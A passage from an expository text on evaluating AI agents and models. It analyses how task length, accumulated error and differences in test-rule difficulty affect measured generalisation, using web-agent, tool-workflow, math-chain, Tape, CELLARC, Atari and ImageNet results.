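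The same problem occurs in web agents, where length is counted in actions instead of tokens. In *Thinking vs. Doing*, Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 12 billion parameters to click, type and search its way through tasks on websites by imitating its own successful attempts. In one experiment, they limited attempts to 5, 10 or 20 steps during training and allowed 30 in the test. Most tasks take around six steps. With a limit of five, the training data contained only quick successes, and the agent often stopped too early in the test despite having steps left. It learned fast at first, then got worse with further training.

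Simply training with a high limit didn't solve the problem. In a larger experiment, Shen, Bai and colleagues compared fixed limits of 10 and 30 with a limit that rose from 10 to 30 during training. The table shows success in percent on two sets of web tasks:

| Step limit in training | WebVoyager | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 55.8 | 18.3 |
| 10 | 59.1 | 23.8 |
| 30 | 45.2 | 19.0 |
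| Rising from 10 to 30 | 64.8 | 26.1 |

The agent with a fixed limit of 30 steps drifted into aimless exploration and ended up worse on WebVoyager than the model it started from. One reason is that a long successful attempt can include many useless clicks, which the training rewards along with the useful ones. The rising limit let the agent learn short solutions first. That agent led the 10-step agent by only 5.7 points on 427 tasks and 2.3 points on 812, so this lead is less certain than its lead over the 30-step agent.

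A tester can check for early stopping without retraining the agent. On 62 WebArena tasks, the researchers told an untrained agent to think again whenever it declared a task finished. It changed its action about a quarter of the time, and its success rate rose from 23% to at least 28%, or about three more tasks. On some sites, too many reminders lowered the success rate because the agent abandoned correct answers.

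## Accumulated error and lost skill in longer tasks

When a task requires more steps, an agent can fail more often without getting worse at any of them. Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, whatever happened before, and the agent can't repair an error. It then completes a task of H steps with probability p^H, shown here in percent:

| Success per step | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps | 32 steps |
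|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 96 | 92 | 85 | 72 |
| 98% | 92 | 85 | 72 | 52 |
| 95% | 81 | 66 | 44 | 19 |

An agent that gets 98% of steps right would have a success rate 20 percentage points lower on 16-step tasks than on 4-step tasks, even though it had lost no skill. Long tasks also magnify small differences between agents. The success rate of an agent that gets 95% of steps right is 15 points below that of an agent that gets 99% right on 4-step tasks, and 53 points below on 32-step tasks.

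### Clustered errors and repairs

The formula p^H assumes that every step is equally reliable. If one error is enough to fail a task, the success rate is q₁ × q₂ × … × q_H, where q_j is the probability of getting step j right after getting every earlier step right. This product can differ from p^H even when steps don't get harder as a task goes on, because errors may cluster in particular tasks. Suppose an agent never errs on half of its tasks and gets 96% of steps right on the other half. Its average accuracy per step is still 98%, but it completes 76% of 16-step tasks instead of the 72% given by p^H. If all its errors fell in 2% of the tasks, it would complete the other 98% at any length.

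Having spare steps to repair errors can greatly raise an agent's completion rate. If a wrong step only wastes an attempt, an agent that gets 90% of steps right completes 19% of 16-step tasks when it has 16 attempts, and 73% when it has 18. An error uses more steps in Tape under rule 204, where the agent clears the tape by flipping each 1. A wrong flip adds a 1 that takes another step to remove, so each error uses two steps. With 16 ones on the tape and a horizon of 32, the agent can make eight errors and still clear the tape.

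These figures assume that the agent has a fresh chance to choose correctly after each error. An agent with no memory and no randomness may not get one. If a wrong move leaves the environment unchanged, the agent will repeat that move until time runs out.

### Testing each step from a correct state

Nie, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, tested whether the skill itself changes with task length. Their language models transform tables with software tools, for example by sorting or filtering rows. A workflow of length H requires H operations, each applied to the output of the one before. At every step the model sees all the tables so far and two recipes, one for the correct next operation and one from elsewhere in the same workflow. It chooses a recipe and writes the tool call. If the call is wrong, the software rejects it and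 leaves the tables unchanged, but the call still counts toward the limit of 2H.

The models learned by supervised fine-tuning, which means imitating examples of correct calls, and not by reinforcement learning. Each training set for the smallest model, which has 1.7 billion parameters, contained 800 such calls. The table shows how many of 20 new workflows it completed:

| Training | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
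|---|---|---|---|
| None on workflows | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4-step workflows only | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Separately at each length | 20 | 20 | 17 |

The same model can therefore learn 16-step workflows from the same number of examples. Accumulated error can't explain the zero in the middle row. A score of 20 out of 20 is compatible with a true success rate as low as 84%. Even at that rate, a constant p would give a success rate of about 50% at 16 steps, and the chance of 20 failures in a row would be about one in a million.

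A *correct-prefix test* measures the loss of skill directly. Before each decision, the experimenter restores the state that a perfect agent would have reached, so earlier mistakes can't affect later choices. After the fourth step, the model trained on 4-step workflows chose correctly 68.8% of the time in 8-step workflows and 50.4% in 16-step ones. An agent that picked between the two recipes at random and wrote the call correctly would score 50%.

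On a second set of 20 workflows, Nie and colleagues measured accuracy in blocks of four steps. It was 98.8% in the first block, then 75.0%, 61.3% and 52.5%. If accuracy had stayed at 98.8%, the model would have completed about 16 of the 20 workflows at 16 steps, compared with 19 at 4 steps, but it completed none. On this estimate, accumulated error accounts for about three of the 19 lost workflows, and the fall in skill accounts for the other 16.

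Multiplying the accuracies of the individual steps also gives a prediction for a model that never repairs an error. The researchers ran the same model with a view that shows only the contents of the two newest tables, which allows a second comparison:

| Contents shown | Steps | Predicted completions without repairs | Actual completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tables | 4 | 19.0 | 19 |
| All tables | 8 | 6.0 | 8 |
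| All tables | 16 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Two newest tables | 4 | 19.0 | 19 |
| Two newest tables | 8 | 12.5 | 13 |
| Two newest tables | 16 | 5.1 | 4 |

The predictions fit well, so this model seems to have repaired few of its errors, although it had twice as many calls as it needed. If every call after the fourth step had had an independent 50% chance of success, the model would have completed more than 80% of the 16-step workflows. It probably repeated its mistakes, because it always writes its most probable call, and after a rejection its prompt differs only in the error message and the number of calls left.

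A larger model, with 27 billion parameters and no workflow training, behaved quite differently. After the fourth step of 16-step workflows, it chose correctly 82.1% of the time. Without repairs, it should have completed at most 9% of the workflows, but it completed 16 of 20, with at least one rejected call in every attempt. For that model, p^H would be a very poor estimate of the completion rate.

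Comparing how well two agents recover from errors is difficult because they make different errors at different times. Nie and colleagues therefore gave 8-billion-parameter models the same rejected call after four correct ones. A model trained on the full view of the tables then finished all 50 workflows without another rejection.

### Longer tasks also look different

As a workflow gets longer, more tables accumulate in the model's input. Nie and colleagues' "compact view" gives the model the name of every table but only the contents that the correct next operation uses. With this view, the 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 4-step workflows completed 20 of 20 workflows at 8 steps and 18 of 20 at 16. Its accuracy after the fourth step rose to 100% in the 8-step workflows and 98.3% in the 16-step ones. The model could evidently carry out a long series of calls when given the state in this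 form.

The compact view also gives a hint, because the software uses the right answer to decide what to hide. If the wrong recipe needs a hidden table, the model can identify the right one by looking at which contents are visible. The researchers tested how much such a hint helps by naming the correct input outright. At 16 steps, the model then completed 7 of 20 workflows with all contents visible, up from none, and 19 of 20 in the compact view. The hint therefore explains some, but not all, of the compact view's benefit.

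The amount of text doesn't seem to be the main problem either. Adding eight irrelevant tables to 8-step workflows raised the average input from 542 to 2,390 tokens, but completions fell only from 8 to 7 out of 20. Showing only the two newest tables, which can be done without knowing the right answer, improved individual decisions but left most 16-step workflows unfinished.

Changing the form of the observation can make an agent fail completely even when the task length stays the same. Three models trained on 16-step workflows in the compact view each completed 50 of 50 new 16-step workflows in that view and 0 of 50 with all contents visible. Agents may therefore do worse on longer tasks partly because the observations are unfamiliar. On Tape, the observation always has 33 numbers, but a similar problem could arise if longer tasks began from tapes with more 1s than the agent usually saw in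 training.

Correct-prefix tests also have a weakness, because they use states from an expert's path and the agent may reach different ones. Nie and colleagues found an example when they trained the 27-billion-parameter model on ScienceWorld, a text simulator of elementary science tasks. The model trained on tasks of mixed lengths agreed with 82% of the expert's actions, compared with 70% for the model trained only on short tasks. But the mixed-length model completed only 27 of 90 attempts, while the short-task model completed 46.

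The tests can also penalise valid alternatives. In workflows that branched, the researchers found 65 choices that differed from the expected one but were legal and made progress. Under Tape's rule 204, flipping any 1 is correct, so a tester should check whether the flip brings the goal closer rather than whether it matches a planner's choice.

### Waypoints on the way to distant goals

Waypoints offer another way to find out why an agent fails at long tasks. Myers and colleagues, whose agents trained on nearby goals and faced distant ones, call a policy *planning invariant* if it takes the same action toward a goal as toward a waypoint that a planner has chosen on the way there:

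π(a | s, g) = π(a | s, w), where w = PLAN(s, g)

Here s is the current state, g the goal and w the waypoint. A policy has *horizon generalisation* if being optimal for every start-goal pair less than some distance c apart implies that it is optimal for all pairs, however far apart.

Myers and colleagues' theorem, which extends optimal behaviour from nearby goals to distant ones by repeated doubling, relies on planning invariance. The main proof assumes deterministic transitions, and an appendix extends it to random ones. They also show that success on short trips isn't enough by itself, by constructing policies without planning invariance that are optimal up to a certain distance but not one step beyond it.

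The theorem starts from a perfect policy, so no error accumulates. For imperfect agents, Myers and colleagues assume that a constant share of success, η, survives each doubling of the distance. If errors are independent and can't be repaired, doubling the distance squares the success rate, so the surviving share shrinks with each doubling. An agent with a 0.98 chance of success at each step would keep 85% of its success when the distance goes from 8 steps to 16, 72% from 16 to 32, and 52% from 32 to 64. An η measured over one doubling could therefore be too high for the next. But a navigating agent can often correct a wrong turn, so its success may fall more slowly.

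To measure planning invariance, the researchers compared each agent's success at distant goals with and without waypoints. A waypoint on the best route doesn't make the trip shorter, so errors can still accumulate. If waypoints help a lot, the agent probably can travel the short legs but chooses poor actions when it aims at a distant goal.

In a small navigation task, one agent estimated distances from short trips and then adjusted them until they obeyed the triangle inequality. It kept nearly all its success at greater distances, and adding waypoints didn't improve its performance. Among agents that used neural networks, those that needed waypoints least also tended to keep the most success when the distance doubled, though this correlation covers only five trained methods. Planning invariance, which means performing equally well with or without waypoints, isn't enough on its own. A random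 policy is perfectly invariant because it ignores both goals and waypoints, but it often fails even at nearby goals. In two harder tests, with a four-legged robot in a maze and a simulated humanoid, the method designed around the triangle inequality again kept more of its success than a standard one.

### Chains of school mathematics problems

In *H1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a language model on progressively longer tasks. They linked problems from GSM8K, a set of school math questions, so that each answer supplies a number for the next problem. In one example, a babysitter's earnings of $10 set the price of a wallet at $100. The buyer is $5 short, so the letter in the next problem is 5 pages long. The model gets a reward only if the last answer in the chain is right.

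The model, Qwen2.5-3B Instruct, solved 82.8% of single problems before this training. The table compares the p^H prediction from that figure with the measured accuracy, in percent:

| Problems in the chain | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted by p^H | 82.8 | 68.5 | 56.7 | 47.0 | 38.9 |
| Before training | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 6.7 | 3.6 |
| Trained on single problems | 86.8 | 37.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
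| Trained on chains of 1, then 2, up to 5 | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 18.8 | 9.8 |

Motwani and colleagues account for the shortfall with an extra factor, σ, for skills that only chains require, such as keeping track of earlier answers:

s_j = p × σ_j × s_{j−1}

Here s_j is the probability of solving every problem correctly up to and including problem j. If chaining added no difficulty, every σ would be 1. The accuracies before training imply σ values of 0.51, 0.69, 0.40 and 0.64 for the second to fifth problems. Chaining therefore adds difficulty at every step, but the added difficulty doesn't grow steadily with depth.

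Some of that loss may come from differences between the problems. Motwani and colleagues put new numbers into the linked problems and recalculated the answers, so the 82.8% comes from problems that differ from those later in the chains. A correct-prefix test, which gives the model each altered problem alone with the earlier answer filled in, would settle this.

The two trained models in the last two rows of the table do about equally well on single problems, but one solves 37% of two-problem chains and the other 59%. Skill at single problems therefore doesn't determine skill at chains. The model that solved 59% had also practised with the altered numbers and the notation for earlier answers, so some of its advantage may come from that practice rather than from keeping track of a longer calculation.

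Training order made a large difference. The learning algorithm compares 16 attempts at the same problem, so it learns nothing when all 16 fail. With a success rate of 3.6%, this would happen for 56% of five-problem chains if they were all equally hard. After training on chains of up to four problems, the success rate on five was 9.2%, and the share would fall to 21%. Models trained only on five-problem chains, or on a mix of all five lengths, did worse on five-problem chains than the original model.

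The mixture's failure is puzzling because accuracy on two-problem chains dropped from 35% to 13%. In the researchers' theoretical analysis, mixing the lengths only slows learning, by a factor roughly equal to the number of lengths.

These results include tests on chains longer than those used in training. The model trained on up to four problems scored 18.2% on four-problem chains and 9.2% on five-problem chains. Further training on five-problem chains raised the five-problem score only to 9.8%, so lack of practice at that length seems to explain little of the drop, unless the extra training was ineffective. On chains of six, seven and eight problems, which were longer than any in training, the final model scored 3.5%, 3.2% and 2.2%, compared with 0%, 0.8% and 0% for the original model.

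### Grouping tasks by the length of an expert's plan

Testers can't always build tasks to a chosen length. They can instead group existing tasks by the number of steps in an expert's solution, as Rong, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SERO*, did for ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as heating or cleaning an object. They trained a language model with GraphGPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm for agents, and then added their own method, SERO. When an attempt fails, SERO restores a state that the agent reached, lets a planner continue from there and trains the agent on the planner's actions. These are success rates in percent, with the variation between three test runs:

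| Tasks | Training | Up to 5 steps | 6 steps | 7 or more steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | GraphGPO | 90.4 ± 1.6 | 91.7 ± 4.3 | 90.0 ± 7.1 |
| In-distribution | With SERO | 98.7 ± 1.2 | 98.4 ± 1.4 | 90.1 ± 5.1 |
| Out-of-distribution | GraphGPO | 89.0 ± 3.1 | 91.9 ± 3.6 | 83.5 ± 6.2 |
| Out-of-distribution | With SERO | 95.2 ± 2.2 | 91.6 ± 1.5 | 87.3 ± 1.4 |

The range of task lengths is too narrow to show much. If the GraphGPO agent had a constant per-step success rate p and never repaired its mistakes, its 89.0% success rate on out-of-distribution tasks of five steps would fall to 84.9% at seven. The measured rate at seven steps is close to that, at 83.5%, but it varies by more than the predicted drop of 4.1 points. Agents also have 50 steps to finish a task, so they have plenty of time to repair mistakes.

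Rong and colleagues conclude that SERO also helps with long out-of-distribution tasks. The gain there is 3.8 points, which is again smaller than the variation in the GraphGPO score, and the gain on long in-distribution tasks is only 0.1 points. The clearest improvements are on the shortest tasks, at 8.3 points in-distribution and 6.2 out-of-distribution.

The kind of task can matter more than its length. On in-distribution tasks, the GraphGPO agent succeeded at every cleaning task but only 81% of the cooling tasks, so a length group with more cooling tasks would look harder regardless of length. The same problem affects ScienceWorld, where task lengths vary much more. After training only on tasks of at most 24 actions, Nie and colleagues' model completed 26 of 30 attempts at new tasks of that length and 5 of 30 at tasks of 41 to 100 actions. The long tasks tended to come from different task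 families, which may explain part of the drop.

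## Why the training and test rules are seldom equally hard

Transition rules can differ widely in difficulty. In Tape, every agent wins immediately under rule 0, and no agent can win under rule 255. If rule 0 is in the training set and rule 255 is in the test set, even a random agent has an ID–OOD gap. A gap can therefore come from how the rules were split, from the agent's lack of practice with the test rules, or from both.

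### Splitting a gap with a reference score

A reference score helps to separate these causes. Let A be the agent's average score on a set of rules, and let V be the average score of some reference on the same rules, such as a planner that knows every rule. Then

A_train − A_test = (V_train − V_test) + [(V_test − A_test) − (V_train − A_train)]

V_train − V_test, the fall in the reference's own score, estimates the difficulty difference. The expression in square brackets is the *extra shortfall*, which is how much further the agent falls below the reference on the test rules than on the training rules, and it estimates the transfer loss. Suppose a planner wins 60% of episodes on the training rules and 50% on the test rules, while an agent wins 40% and 20%. The agent's gap is 20 points. Harder rules account for 10 of them, and the growth in the agent's shortfall from 20 points to 30 accounts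 for the other 10.

The equation holds for any V because the V terms cancel, so you can't detect a bad choice of reference by checking the arithmetic. The extra shortfall equals the transfer loss only if an agent with equal practice on both sets would fall short of the reference by the same amount on each. A reference trained only on the training rules would be a poor choice, because its own score would drop on the test rules through lack of practice, and that drop would be included in the equation as difficulty.

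*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) makes a related split for supervised learning, attributing a model's extra error on new data to three sources: harder examples of a familiar kind, changed relationships between inputs and answers, and examples that were rare or absent in training. Harder examples would probably stay hard even for a model trained on the new data.

A split can produce a large gap with no transfer loss whatsoever. Suppose an agent wins 50% of episodes under stable rules, 20% under periodic rules and none under chaotic rules, and that these rates are exactly the same for training and held-out rules:

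| Type of rule | Success in both sets | Share of training rules | Share of held-out rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 50% | 30% | 2 of 30 |
| Periodic | 20% | 40% | 6 of 30 |
| Chaotic | 0% | 30% | 22 of 30 |
| Average success | | 23% | 7.3% |

The gap is 15.7 points, even though this agent does as well on new rules of each type as on old ones. With the same mix of rule types in both sets, the gap would be zero. The held-out shares of each type are those of Tape's main split, and the training shares are invented.

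### Tape's main results

Pan published two sets of main results. The January 2026 version tested five held-out rules, and the April revision tested 30, with 20 seeds for each agent. These are some of the success rates, in percent:

| Agent | January, training rules | January, held-out rules | April, training rules | April, held-out rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlaNet-MPC | 79.4 | 13.3 | Not tested | Not tested |
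| PEARL-DQN | 54.6 | 30.7 | 7.4 | 4.8 |
| DQN | 54.4 | 17.3 | 7.3 | 4.8 |
| PPO | 40.6 | 9.7 | 7.0 | 4.2 |

Absolute scores can't be compared between versions because the January version doesn't state its tape length or horizon. The January gaps are very large, but five rules are a very small sample. DQN's scores in the training-rule experiment had a standard deviation of about 41 points. If most of that spread is between rules, the average over five randomly drawn rules would typically miss the overall average by about 18 points (41/√5), even with no transfer loss. PEARL-DQN's 24-point gap could easily come from an unlucky draw of rules, and DQN's 37-point gap might too, but PlaNet-MPC's 66-point gap would be more than three times the typical error.

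PlaNet-MPC plans ahead with a model of the dynamics that it learned in training. It beat PEARL-DQN by 25 points on the training rules and lost to it by 17 on the held-out ones. Harder rules would usually lower both agents' scores without reversing their order, so a reversal is better evidence of transfer loss than a gap between training and held-out scores. A planner whose model is wrong under the new rules can choose badly at every move, with high confidence. But with five rules, the 95% intervals on the held-out scores run from 2% to 25% for PlaNet-MPC and from 2% to 60% for PEARL-DQN, so the reversal could also be chance. Pan did not firmly rank the agents from these results.

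The April results are far more precise. Every agent scored between 6% and 8% on the training rules and roughly 4% to 6% on the held-out ones, with gaps of 2.4 to 3.1 points. With 20 seeds, there is little doubt that these agents do worse on these 30 held-out rules. But each seed repeated the training with the same choice of rules. An average score of 4.8% over 30 rules is equivalent to always winning on 1.4 rules and never on the rest. Replacing one rule that no agent wins with rule 0 would raise every agent's held-out score by 3.3 points, which is more than any of the gaps.

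### What the planner scored on the held-out rules

The composition of the test set therefore matters a great deal, and 22 of its 30 rules are chaotic. Pan ran the true-rule planner for one episode under each held-out rule:

| Type of rule | Episodes | Wins | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Periodic | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| Chaotic | 22 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 30 | 2 | 6.7% |

The planner's headline score is 18.7%. If we use that as V_train and 6.7% as V_test, the difference in difficulty is 12 points, nearly five times DQN's gap of 2.5 points. DQN scores 11.4 points below the planner on the training rules and 1.9 points below it on the held-out rules, so its extra shortfall is −9.5 points, which read literally would mean that lack of practice helped DQN.

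That can't be right, and the figure is unreliable. DQN wins only 7.3% of episodes to begin with, so it couldn't lose 12 points however hard the test rules were. Subtraction works badly when the agent and the reference are this far apart. The planner also won just 2 of 30 episodes on the held-out rules, which fits any true win rate from about 2% to 21%. Over that range, the extra shortfall runs from about −14 points to +5. The planner's zero wins under chaotic rules are weak evidence that winning is impossible, because a planner that won 10% of chaotic episodes would still lose 22 in a row about one time in ten.

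The headline score may not be a fair V_train either. Pan describes it as a reference for a mix of rules, measured over more episodes, and warns against comparing it directly with the scores by type. The warning also applies to dividing agents' scores by it. DQN's 4.8% on held-out rules is 26% of the headline score but 72% of the planner's score in the 30 test episodes.

A planner's score can also be a poor guide to which rules are hard for a learning agent. In another of Pan's experiments, DQN agents were trained and tested on the same single rule, on the full-sized tape. They won essentially every episode under rules 0 and 4 and none under rules 108, 204, 30 and 110. The planner had won every episode under rules 108 and 204 on the half-sized tape. A test set full of rules like 204 would be very hard for those agents but would look easy if judged by a planner's score.

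### The Bayesian controller

The controller that keeps a probability for every candidate rule is a more useful reference, because it succeeds more often than the planner and has no learned weights. Its success rate fell from 27.3% on the training rules to 20.2% on the held-out ones. If the controller starts with all 256 rules as candidates, the whole 7.1-point drop is due to the held-out rules being harder. If it starts with only the training rules, some of the drop is a kind of transfer loss, because the held-out rules are not among its candidates.

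Suppose the controller's drop is due entirely to the held-out rules being harder. The controller lost 7.1 points and DQN lost 2.5, so DQN's extra shortfall is again negative, at −4.6 points. But the controller kept 74% of its success, while DQN kept 66%. Had DQN also kept 74%, it would have scored 5.4% on the held-out rules instead of 4.8%, so difficulty would explain 1.9 points of its gap and transfer loss about 0.6. DQN therefore shows transfer loss only when the drops are compared as proportions.

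Pan defends the split by arguing that nobody picked hard rules. Farthest-point sampling chose the split automatically, and the paper reports the resulting mix. This method probably produced the large share of chaotic rules because the "chaotic" label covers such a wide range of activity. That share would be harmless if about 73% of the training rules were chaotic too, and anyone can check this by counting them in the released lists.

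Disclosing that the rules differ in difficulty doesn't remove the effect of that difference on the scores. Pan still attributes the gap mainly to the change of rule, because the observations, actions and goal stay the same. That rules out a changed interface as the cause, but not harder rules, since difficulty changes along with the rule number. Other measurements are ambiguous in the same way. For example, DreamerV3's one-step prediction error rose from 0.12 on training rules to 0.15 on held-out ones, which could mean that its model had learned the wrong rules or that chaotic tapes are harder to predict. The five alternative splits might help, but Pan uses them to show how much the held-out score varies and doesn't claim that the gap is similar in each.

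### A test set chosen to be hard

Some designers make the test set harder on purpose. For *CELLARC*, Lžičař (2025) built prediction puzzles from cellular automata with two to six colours. A model sees five example rows of cells before and after the rule is applied, and must predict the result for a sixth row. Unlike Tape, *CELLARC* has no actions or episodes. Lžičař first put the hardest puzzles in an *extrapolation* set. These puzzles had the most active and disordered rules, and their examples revealed the fewest of the local patterns needed for the answer. Every rule in that set is chaotic. Lžičař then drew the training set and an *interpolation* test set at random from the remaining puzzles.

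The best of the small models, a Transformer with about 10 million parameters, predicted 58.0% of cells correctly on the interpolation set and 32.4% on the extrapolation set. That looks like a severe failure to generalise until one sees how methods with no training did:

| Method | Interpolation | Extrapolation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Transformer | 58.0 | 32.4 | 25.6 |
| Lookup table made from the five examples | 52.5 | 29.8 | 22.7 |
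| Always the commonest colour in the examples | 50.4 | 28.2 | 22.2 |
| A random colour for each cell | 29.7 | 17.6 | 12.1 |

An untrained method has no transfer loss, so its gap between the two sets can be used to estimate how much harder the extrapolation puzzles are. With the most-common-colour method as the reference, difficulty accounts for 22.2 points of the Transformer's gap and 3.4 points remain. With random guessing as the reference, 13.5 points remain, but that is probably too high. The random-guessing score depends only on the number of colours per puzzle, which works out to about 3.4 in the interpolation set (1/0.297) and 5.7 in the extrapolation set (1/0.176), so it doesn't reflect anything else that makes the extrapolation puzzles harder.

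OpenAI's language model GPT-5 had no training on these puzzles beyond whatever its general training contained. On samples of 100 puzzles from each set, it scored 62.3% and 48.1%, a gap of 14.2 points. The Transformer's gap on the same samples was 33.1 points, which is 18.9 points larger. Samples of 100 are noisy, but the comparison shows that a more capable solver could do much better on the hard puzzles than the simple methods suggest. The Transformer's low score on those puzzles may reflect a weak model as much as unfamiliar rules.

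The kinds of rule also differ between the sets. Totalistic rules, whose output depends only on the sum of the nearby colours, make up 87% of the extrapolation set and 24% of the training set. The models still trained on about 23,000 totalistic puzzles, but these did not include the hardest totalistic rules. The scores don't separate the effect of this missing training from the effect of the rules' difficulty.

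*CellARC*, Lžičař's 2026 revision of the same work, describes the extrapolation set as "difficulty-skewed rather than family-balanced" and adds new tests with a balanced mix of families. It also notes that some cells cannot be predicted with certainty. If a rule could be any table of patterns and outputs, five examples give no information about a pattern they don't contain, and even a perfect reasoner would have to guess its output. An ideal solver's score would therefore also fall when the examples contain fewer patterns.

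Benchmark builders can favour hard test sets without ranking tasks by difficulty. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of data sets for testing models under real-world changes, includes only data sets on which standard models show a large drop in performance. That criterion is reasonable for a benchmark about such drops, but it makes a split with a harder test set more likely to be included. The builders tried to construct a suitable in-distribution comparison for each data set, but practical limits often kept them from constructing the one they wanted.

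### Easier games that agents fail

If the test rules are easier than the training rules, the gap between training and test scores understates how much the agent loses through unfamiliarity. An agent that loses 10 points because the rules are unfamiliar and gains 10 because they are easier shows no gap. If an agent's score falls even though the test rules are easier, difficulty can't explain the drop.

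Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, looked for such cases in Atari games. They altered the memory of the running game to produce variants, most of them simpler than the original, and tested agents that had trained only on the original. To check that the variants really were simpler, they had people play too. Each of the 128 people in the final data played one game, with 10 to 15 minutes of practice, 15 minutes of the original for a score and then 15 minutes of the variant. These are average scores before and after the change:

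| Game and change | DQN | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: the cars stand still | 27 → 0 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Frostbite: the ice floes are lined up and still | 5,431 → 198 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Seaquest: no enemies | 5,916 → 268 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: a different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

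In Freeway the player steers a chicken across a road. Crossing is trivial when the cars are stationary, but DQN stopped crossing altogether in that variant. People's score doubled, so with them as the reference, the difficulty difference is −18 points and the extra shortfall is 45. The gap of 27 is the sum of the two and therefore understates how badly DQN transferred. IMPALA, a different learning method with a larger network, kept its score, so a trained network can handle the variant.

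Over the 15 games, people's scores rose on 13, fell slightly on Bank Heist and fell clearly on Ms. Pac-Man. IMPALA did best of the standard agents but still lost more than half its score on 10 games. In one variant of Asterix its score rose from about 3,500 to 240,000, but random play also earns nine times as many points in that variant as in the original, so raw scores from two versions of a game may not be on the same scale.

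The comparison with people is imperfect because they could learn during their 15 minutes with the variant, whereas the agents' weights were fixed. People also always played the variant last, when they had more practice and were more tired. Delfosse and colleagues suspect that fatigue affected the Ms. Pac-Man result. Some of the changes also remove chances to score along with dangers. In Seaquest, random play scores 70 points in the original and none once the enemies are gone, so an agent that had learned to collect points by shooting would have nothing left to shoot, though its policy may have been good for the original game. These problems cast doubt on the exact size of the extra shortfall, but they hardly affect the Freeway result, where the goal is the same and the obstacles stop moving.

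Delfosse and colleagues conclude that the agents rely on shortcuts, such as watching the opponent's paddle in Pong to judge where the ball is. They acknowledge that their variants have no common scale of difficulty, which makes it hard to say how serious a given drop in performance is.

### The ImageNet retest

Image-recognition researchers argued over the same question for a long time. For almost a decade, they had compared classifiers on the same test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected 10,000 new images, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images, with the best model falling from 82.9% to 72.2%.

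Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts: one from years of tuning models to the old test images, one from a difference in kind between the old and new images, and one from random sampling error. With 10,000 images, sampling error could explain about one point. Tuning should have hurt the newest models most, since they came after the most rounds of it, but the ranking of the models barely changed and the better models had slightly smaller drops. That leaves the difference between the images as the main explanation.

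They then drew three test sets from the same pool of candidates. For each image they knew what share of paid annotators had agreed that it showed the labelled object:

| How the images were chosen | Average agreement | Change in accuracy from the original test set |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original images' agreement | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Agreement of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The highest agreement in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

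All three sets were new to the models, and the researchers had removed wrongly labelled images from each. Accuracy varied by 14 points depending on which set was used, so the result of the retest depended mostly on a detail of how the images were selected.

The matched set shows the largest drop, even though matching the sets on annotator agreement should have removed the difference in difficulty. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found that the measured agreement was partly luck, because only about ten annotators had judged each image. A new image from a pool of mostly doubtful images may reach 75% agreement by luck, while an original image with the same figure is more likely to be a clear one. When 40 annotators judged each image afresh, agreement was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. After correcting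 for this, Engstrom and colleagues found that about 8 points of an 11.7-point drop came from new images that were harder than their measured agreement suggested. They could not account for the other 3.6 points.

Later work also found problems with the scoring. Many photographs show several objects but have only one official label. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) reports that the drop shrinks noticeably across 315 networks when any valid label counts as correct. Wrong labels can also make images seem harder than they are. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) picked out the new images that models tend to get wrong. A separate group of models scored 72% on all the new images, 23% on the selected ones, and 45% on the selected ones whose labels proved correct, so bad labels accounted for nearly half of the apparent extra difficulty. Similarly, a Tape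 rule that makes the goal unreachable lowers an agent's score regardless of its skill.

Human accuracy, by contrast, suggests that the old and new image sets are equally hard. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues trained five people to classify the images. They did equally well on both sets, while every model did worse on the new one. By this measure, the whole drop in model accuracy is extra shortfall, whereas by annotator agreement most of it is due to difficulty. Both can be true because an image can be harder for a network without being harder for a careful person. Similarly, rule 204 is easy for a planner but was impossible for the DQN agents that trained on it alone.

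Recht and colleagues also suggested a simple model of difficulty, as an illustration and not as the true explanation. Each classifier has a skill s, and the difficulty of the images follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The accuracy is then

accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

where Φ turns the result into a probability (0 gives 50%, 1 gives 84% and −1 gives 16%). If the new images are harder by a constant amount and equally varied, every classifier moves down by the same distance inside the brackets. In percentage points the drops can differ, because a given distance costs most near 50% and little near 0% or 100%. The ImageNet results come close to this. The best model fell by 0.36 on this scale and AlexNet, a much older network, by 0.31, although their drops in points were 10.7 and 12.5.

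The same calculation on Tape's April results gives a fall of 0.23 for the Bayesian controller, 0.21 for DQN and 0.27 for PPO with domain randomisation. By this measure, DQN lost no more than a controller that may have been equally prepared for both sets, so its gap can be explained without any transfer loss. A bell curve is a rough fit for a pool in which some rules are won automatically and others never, so this result is no better established than the 0.6 points of transfer loss from division or the −4.6 from subtraction.

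## Separating difficulty from failure to generalise

Tape's published scores are not enough to determine how much of DQN's gap is transfer loss. The tester needs more data, such as scores for each type of rule, a reference measured on both sets of rules, or scores from agents trained on the test rules. Each option depends on an assumption about what an equally prepared agent would have scored.

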